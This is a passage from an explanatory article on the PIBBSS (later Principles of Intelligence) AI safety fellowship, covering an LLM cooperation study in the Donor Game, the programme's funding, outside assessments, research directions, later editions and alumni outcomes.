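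where *c* is the cost of giving, *b* is the benefit to the recipient, and *q* is the chance of knowing the recipient's record. Here the benefit is twice the cost, so donors would need to know the record more than half the time. Even then the norm can decay. Some players give to everybody, which costs them nothing while everyone is generous, but if they become common, free riders can return. More stable norms require donors to distinguish someone who refused to help a cheat from someone who was merely selfish. That is why Vallinder and Hughes gave donors information about their partners' partners.

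Cooperation increased over the generations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, changed little with Gemini 1.5 Flash and fell with GPT-4o. In the best run for each model, the share that Claude gave away rose by an average of 4.35% per generation, while GPT-4o's fell by 1.65%. When donors could see only one round back, the increase was weaker for Claude and vanished for Gemini, as the theory predicts.

Vallinder and Hughes also let donors spend their own resources to take resources away from a partner, because punishment helps people cooperate in laboratory experiments. Gemini punished in about 14% of encounters, and its populations became poorer. Claude's populations became richer, although it punished in only 0.06% of encounters. The threat of punishment alone may have been enough to produce this gain, but the runs varied so much that chance could also explain some of it.

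Each model had five runs, and Claude succeeded in three. In those three, the average first-generation donation was between 50% and 54%, compared with 44% and 47% in the two failures. Vallinder and Hughes suspected a threshold below which a population never learns to cooperate, but five runs are too few to establish one.

Evolution may not have caused the change at all. New copies of Claude were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, while new copies of GPT-4o were often less so. Claude may make any strategy it rewrites a little kinder, in which case generosity would rise even if the survivors were chosen at random. Vallinder and Hughes raised this possibility and couldn't rule it out. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026), a later study of selection among language models, included a comparison condition without selection for this reason.

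The ranking of the models did not hold in a later study. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) tested four newer models in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or betray each other. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini was the most cooperative, whereas OpenAI's earlier model had come last in the Donor Game. Both the game and the models were different, so either might explain the reversal.

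Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) reached a gloomier result in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*. They simulated 512 people who each used an AI assistant and tended to copy the choices of anyone who was doing better. When the assistants played in large groups, selfish strategies took over and everyone ended up worse off. But players could see only how many others had cooperated, not who, so nobody could build a reputation. The result doesn't contradict Vallinder and Hughes, because it shows what can happen without the mechanism they were studying.

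Of the three projects, Vallinder's is the best example of epistemic translation. The game, the conditions for evolution and the reason to vary what donors could see all came from the study of cultural evolution. That field also helped to show where the comparison might fail, since a language model that rewrites advice may push a whole population in one direction. PIBBSS noted, though, that the project fitted the path Vallinder was already on, so the fellowship may have changed his career less than Clarke's.

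### A narrower range of subjects

Vallinder's project was also the only one of the 12 in 2024 that was mainly about social behaviour. Six of the 12 dealt directly with language models, compared with about five of 18 the year before. Others were largely mathematical. Yevgeny Liokumovich, an assistant professor at the University of Toronto, worked on singular learning theory, which studies models where many different parameter settings produce the same behaviour. Magdalena Wache wrote a formal account of how causes at one level of description relate to causes at another.

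This drift solved one problem from 2022, when projects on current machine-learning methods had gone worst. By 2024 some of the most successful work was on those methods. The organisers had partly chosen this direction, as they had been moving towards more concrete research since late 2023. But many other AI safety programmes would welcome a mathematician who extends a theory of machine learning, and that work doesn't need ideas from biology or the study of society. PIBBSS called the diversity of its research its usual strength and planned a better balance for 2025.

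## Funding, outside opinion and the editions of 2025 and 2026

The fellowship ran on fairly small grants for its first few years. The Long-Term Future Fund supported the first edition. *What can we learn from biological and social systems* named the Swiss and Stanford Existential Risk Initiatives and a research centre at Charles University in Prague as partners. Much larger grants followed in 2025.

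| Date | Funder | Amount | For |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Open Philanthropy | $239,000 | Summer fellowship |
| 2023 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $186,000 | The organisation |
| September 2024 | Ryan Kidd, through Manifund | $25,000 | The organisation |
| April 2025 | Open Philanthropy | $1,686,290 | Summer fellowship |
| 2025 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $1,014,000 | The organisation |

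Open Philanthropy's records list the first fellowship grant, and Good Ventures' *PIBBSS — AI Safety Summer Fellowship (2025)* lists the second. Austin Chen of Manifund, a website where donors fund charitable projects, gave the 2023 figure for the Survival and Flourishing Fund after a quick search. The 2025 figure comes from Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems (PIBBSS)*. That figure includes pledges to match other people's donations, so the organisation may not have received all of it.

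Stipends are a small part of what a cohort costs. For 20 fellows on $3,000 a month, they come to:

20 × 3 × $3,000 = $180,000

This leaves out housing, office space, retreats, travel, research expenses and the organisers' salaries. In a funding request on Manifund, PIBBSS estimated that each additional fellow would cost about $30,000, more than three times the stipend. At that rate, 20 fellows would cost $600,000, more than the two 2023 grants combined. PIBBSS said the estimate might be too high, because costs per person fall as a programme grows.

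The same request set out three budgets. With $1.2 million, PIBBSS could operate for a year with four technical staff and ten fellows. Its main request was for $3 million, which would pay for 18 months, seven staff and 20 fellows. With $5.1 million, it could run for two years and hold two fellowships of 20 people each. The 2025 grants add up to about $2.7 million, close to the main request.

This was a big change for an organisation that, as far as Gavin Leech knew, usually had less than a year's money in hand. Leech, who had volunteered on the admissions team, thought such short-term funding was awkward for a programme that relied on a few big successes over the long term.

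### Ryan Kidd's assessment

The most detailed outside opinion came from Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with AI safety mentors. Manifund gives some people a budget to grant as they see fit, and Kidd gave $25,000 of his to PIBBSS. He set out his reasons in *Why I funded PIBBSS* (2024).

Kidd thought PIBBSS mainly supported basic research that other institutions neglected. Some of it was unlikely to succeed, but it might be critical if the usual plans failed. One such plan is to build an AI system just good enough to do alignment research and have it solve the remaining problems. That plan might fail, or AI might suddenly become so capable that existing safety methods no longer applied. Kidd considered MATS's own mix of basic and applied research better overall. But MATS and the AI companies already did plenty of applied work, so he saw more value in a second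 programme that concentrated on basic research.

James, a commenter on the LessWrong version of *Why I funded PIBBSS*, doubted that anyone would use this research even in the bad scenarios. He expected developers to press ahead with much easier methods that rely on AI improving gradually. He thought they would probably be fine without the theory if AI did improve gradually, and that everyone would die anyway if it didn't. After some discussion, he accepted that theory would matter more if progress towards general AI stalled, or if people needed it to check alignment research done by AI systems.

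Kidd also wanted to support people he called connectors, who bridge theory and experiment and sometimes start new fields of research. He thought they usually needed years to develop and that a programme for them should ideally last 12 to 24 months. MATS lasted ten weeks, with an optional four-month extension, and chose people for their fit with its mentors rather than for their original ideas.

But the PIBBSS fellowship has much the same limits. It lasts three months, and Lucas Teixeira, the research director, wrote in reply to the post that mentors made the final decisions on applicants. Kidd's argument fits the organisation's separate affiliate programme much better.

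The results Kidd praised also came from both programmes. He highlighted Weil's work on tort law, Martín Soto's on decision theory and Adam Shai's on interpretability. Weil did his work as a fellow, while Shai was an affiliate.

Kidd admitted that he didn't know how to evaluate speculative basic research. He preferred to defer to experts, and suggested that PIBBSS could provide the expertise. Chen, who approved the grant for Manifund, wrote that he was generally deferring to Kidd. The grant therefore strongly suggests that Kidd trusted the organisers and liked their strategy, but it is weak evidence that the research was good.

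Kidd wrote that he didn't believe he had any conflicts of interest to declare. But in his Manifund profile he describes himself as supporting LISA, the shared office where the fellowship had just spent the summer. Readers would probably have wanted to know that. His job at MATS could also have biased him against the fellowship, since the two programmes presumably compete for donors and mentors.

He donated only the minimum the project needed to receive funding on Manifund, to give other donors time to consider it. He also thought his money would make less difference to PIBBSS, with its large budget and track record, than to a smaller project.

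### How applicants were chosen

One of Kidd's reservations was that he hadn't examined how PIBBSS selected people. MATS had found selection hard, and he expected it to be harder still for basic research. He urged PIBBSS to publish its methods and ask for criticism.

Nesic, who ran operations, replied by describing the process. Board members, alumni, mentors and others who knew the programme well read the applications. Promising applicants then did work trials, which included writing a research proposal, before being interviewed and matched with a mentor. As the programme became more popular, the organisers raised their standards so that about the same number of applicants passed the first stage.

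This is a sensible way to fill 20 places, but all the judges had a connection to PIBBSS. Von Stengel, who had led the 2024 fellowship, agreed with Kidd that PIBBSS was not very good at seeking feedback on its choices. Von Stengel also wanted feedback from people outside AI safety, and thought the field lacked a place to publish work that was mainly basic research. A biologist can judge whether a fellow has used evolutionary theory properly, but is unlikely to come across the work on an AI safety forum.

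### The turn towards experiments

Kidd's other main reservation was that PIBBSS seemed to be moving away from unusual research and towards mainstream interpretability. He thought this would be a mistake even if it attracted more funding, because AI safety needed a home for "weird ideas" and PIBBSS was the best candidate.

Ammann had stepped down as the organisation's leader in June 2024 but remained on its board. She replied that she hadn't been entirely happy with the concrete research from the first two years. She had seen many theories that seemed compelling but never led to anything useful, because the researchers had never had to turn their abstract ideas into testable predictions. She still favoured ambitious theory, but wanted it tested by experiment earlier.

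She also thought that roughly 10% to 15% of a cohort should do experimental machine learning. Above 20%, she would start to worry that the programme was losing something essential. Half of the 2024 projects dealt directly with language models, but that count includes Vallinder's work on cultural evolution, so it overstates how far the fellowship had moved towards experimental machine learning.

Teixeira argued that experiments on present AI were consistent with the founding argument. Like brains and ecosystems, today's AI systems are substitutes for future AI, which nobody can study yet, and they arguably resemble it more closely than brains or ecosystems do. Teixeira added that researchers still had to treat them as substitutes, because forgetting this leads to its own mistakes.

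Another commenter, Adam Scholl, found it hard to imagine that Darwin, Carnot or Shannon had depended much on quick feedback from existing systems, and asked whether PIBBSS would have admitted them. Teixeira thought it would have, and expected that Carnot, a founder of thermodynamics, and Shannon, who founded information theory, had benefited from the industrial advances of their day. This is a fair answer for Carnot and Shannon, whose theories grew out of engineering, but Teixeira didn't discuss Darwin, the only biologist of the three.

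Teixeira also didn't want to limit the fellowship to one person's taste. The fellowship was designed to take more risks than the affiliate programme, where the staff's views on research counted for more.

### The affiliates

The affiliate programme, begun in January 2024, pays established researchers to pursue their own work. The *Affiliate Program* from Principles of Intelligence (PrincInt) offers $6,000 to $10,000 a month for six to 12 months, with help from research engineers and a retreat every quarter. By March 2026 the programme had stopped actively enrolling new affiliates.

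PIBBSS used this programme to pursue research directions it had chosen. In an activity it called horizon scanning, staff wrote reports on possible research agendas and looked for academics who could pursue them. In the summer of 2024, PIBBSS hired the mathematician Dmitry Vaintrob, the physicist Lauren Greenspan and the interpretability researcher Eric Winsor to help set priorities and find people.

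PIBBSS wanted a scientific theory of AI that could support precise guarantees, and it wanted to test that theory on current systems. In the funding request, it compared the present state of AI with early bridge building, when people worked by trial and error and many bridges collapsed. Engineers can now calculate how likely a bridge is to fail under a given load, and PIBBSS wanted to make equally confident predictions about AI.

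PIBBSS thought existing work on interpretability wasn't rigorous enough for this. Researchers attached meaningful labels to the features they found in a network, but in its view they did too little to rule out coincidence.

The best-known affiliate result was *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), by Shai and colleagues. It applied computational mechanics, a theory of what an observer needs to keep track of in order to predict a process. Suppose a process moves between three hidden states and produces a symbol at each step. An observer who sees only the symbols can't be sure of the current state, but can hold a probability *b*(*s*) for each state *s*. After the symbol *x* appears, the observer should update the probability of each possible new state *s′* as follows:

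*b′*(*s′*) = Σₛ *b*(*s*) · P(*x*, *s′* | *s*) / P(*x*)

Here P(*x*, *s′* | *s*) is the chance that the process produces *x* and moves to *s′* if it starts in *s*. Dividing by P(*x*), the overall chance of seeing that symbol, makes the new probabilities add up to one.

Three such probabilities can be drawn as a point inside a triangle. For a process that Shai and colleagues studied, an ideal observer's points form a fractal. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next symbol, and found the same fractal in its internal activity. The network had apparently learned to track the hidden states even though its training rewarded only correct predictions.

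This is stronger evidence than a plausible label, because the theory predicted a detailed shape before anyone looked for it. But the process was small and artificial. Nobody can write down the hidden states behind ordinary language, so the test is much harder to apply to a commercial model.

Shai was a neuroscientist, so the work did bring someone from another field into AI safety. PIBBSS said Teixeira had improved the quality and speed of the experiments, though Ammann noted that the ideas were already relatively mature. Shai later founded a research organisation, Simplex.

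PIBBSS put this paper first in a list of achievements that also included work by fellows. Some of the fellowship's results appeared slowly. Sandbrink and colleagues began one of the listed papers, on learning and motivation, in the 2022 fellowship and published it at a cognitive science conference in 2024. It may be the project on how brains shape their own rewards that excited the organisers in 2022. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's paper on how AI systems could learn social norms took a year, from the 2023 fellowship to a 2024 conference on AI agents.

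Several affiliates later helped lead a new research division. PrincInt's *Introducing PIRAMID* describes the division as using statistical physics to build a scientific basis for interpretability. Its three teams work on theory, interpretability tools and data. The data team builds artificial datasets with a known structure, so that researchers can check whether a tool finds that structure. This work responds to PIBBSS's complaint about features with plausible labels.

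Kidd had therefore been right that the organisation was moving towards interpretability, although an approach based on statistical physics is still fairly unusual.

### The 2025 edition and the new name

The fellowship itself kept a broader range of subjects. For the edition planned for June to September 2025, PIBBSS added a track on cooperative AI, the study of how AI systems can cooperate with each other and with people, with support from the Cooperative AI Foundation. In July 2025 the foundation's *A Look At Our Recent Partnerships To Support Early-Career Researchers* gave Vallinder's project as its example of the track's work. Vallinder had been a fellow in 2024, before PIBBSS announced the track, so the track built on earlier work in the fellowship.

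A funder with a particular interest in cooperation could also help to bring in social scientists, who had been scarce in earlier cohorts.

The foundation still called the organisation PIBBSS that July. By January 2026, when applications for the next summer's fellowship closed, the organisation was using the name Principles of Intelligence. The new name leaves out biological and social systems, which suits an organisation whose own research now draws heavily on physics and mathematics.

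### Mathematicians and two cohorts in a year

In its announcement for 2026, PrincInt advertised two-year positions for mathematicians to research the theory behind interpretability at the Fields Institute, a mathematics centre in Toronto. The positions paid 70,000 to 90,000 Canadian dollars a year.

PrincInt also planned a six-week residency in London with Iliad, an organisation for mathematical research on alignment. It was open to researchers in mathematics, physics and computer science, and offered $6,000 to $15,000 depending on experience. Before the session planned for June 2026, the residency became two programmes, the Iliad Fellowship and a set of intensive courses. Mathematicians could therefore enter the field without taking a place in the PIBBSS fellowship, in principle leaving more places for people from other subjects.

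Some still chose the fellowship, which took place in London in the summer of 2026 and offered $4,000 a month plus help with housing. Stipends for 20 fellows would come to $240,000. Mikhail Mironov's project that summer led to a result in algorithmic information theory, a field far from ecology or law that measures an object's complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces it. A central theorem links that length to the chance that a random program will produce the object, and the result shows that this link fails for one kind of randomised machine.

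PrincInt scheduled its first winter edition for Cape Town, from November 2026 to February 2027. According to the call for applications, about 20 fellows would receive $3,000 a month, accommodation, meals on working days and a return flight. PIBBSS invited applicants from linguistics, media studies, political theory and the humanities, as well as mathematics and the natural sciences.

A second cohort roughly doubles the number of fellows in a year. In 2024 Nesic wrote that it wasn't obvious they would want to expand the fellowship, and that the selection process would need to become more robust if they did. The Cape Town applicants can develop their projects during the interviews, which makes it easier for people new to AI safety to apply, but interviewers have to judge more of an applicant's research potential in conversation.

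### What became of the alumni

By early 2026 PrincInt claimed on its home page that it had placed 73 alumni in government, AI safety labs and universities. In the call for the Cape Town edition, the number was over 73 and the list also included independent research.

This figure is probably close to the number of people who had ever taken part. The first two cohorts had 38 fellows and PIBBSS listed 12 projects for the third, for a total of about 50. Another 20 or so in 2025 would bring that to around 70. If so, the claim is weak evidence of how many people changed direction. Many fellows already worked at universities. Weil, for example, was a law professor at Touro before the fellowship and still is.

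The six people with testimonials on the same page give a better idea of the range. Jan Kirchner moved from neuroscience into alignment, now works at Anthropic and has mentored a fellow. Agustín Martínez Suñé became a postdoc at Oxford after a PhD in computer science, and said the fellowship had played a key role in his move into AI safety. Eleni Angelou went on to a fellowship at the Oxford Centre for the Governance of AI.

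Herrmann, who worked on optimisation in 2022, became an assistant professor of philosophy at the University of North Carolina. He wrote that, years later, the fellowship still influenced how he thought about his work. Joel Christoph, an economist, said the fellowship had led to publishable research. Weil kept his post but changed his subject, and credited the organisation with giving him his start in AI safety.

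PrincInt chose these people, so they are likely to be among its best cases, but only some of them left their original field. The others stayed and brought an interest in AI risk to their work there. A count of people hired by AI safety organisations would not include them.

Leech offered less formal evidence, writing that impressive new people he met in AI safety had quite often entered the field or become professionals through PIBBSS. His work on admissions may have made him more likely to notice them.
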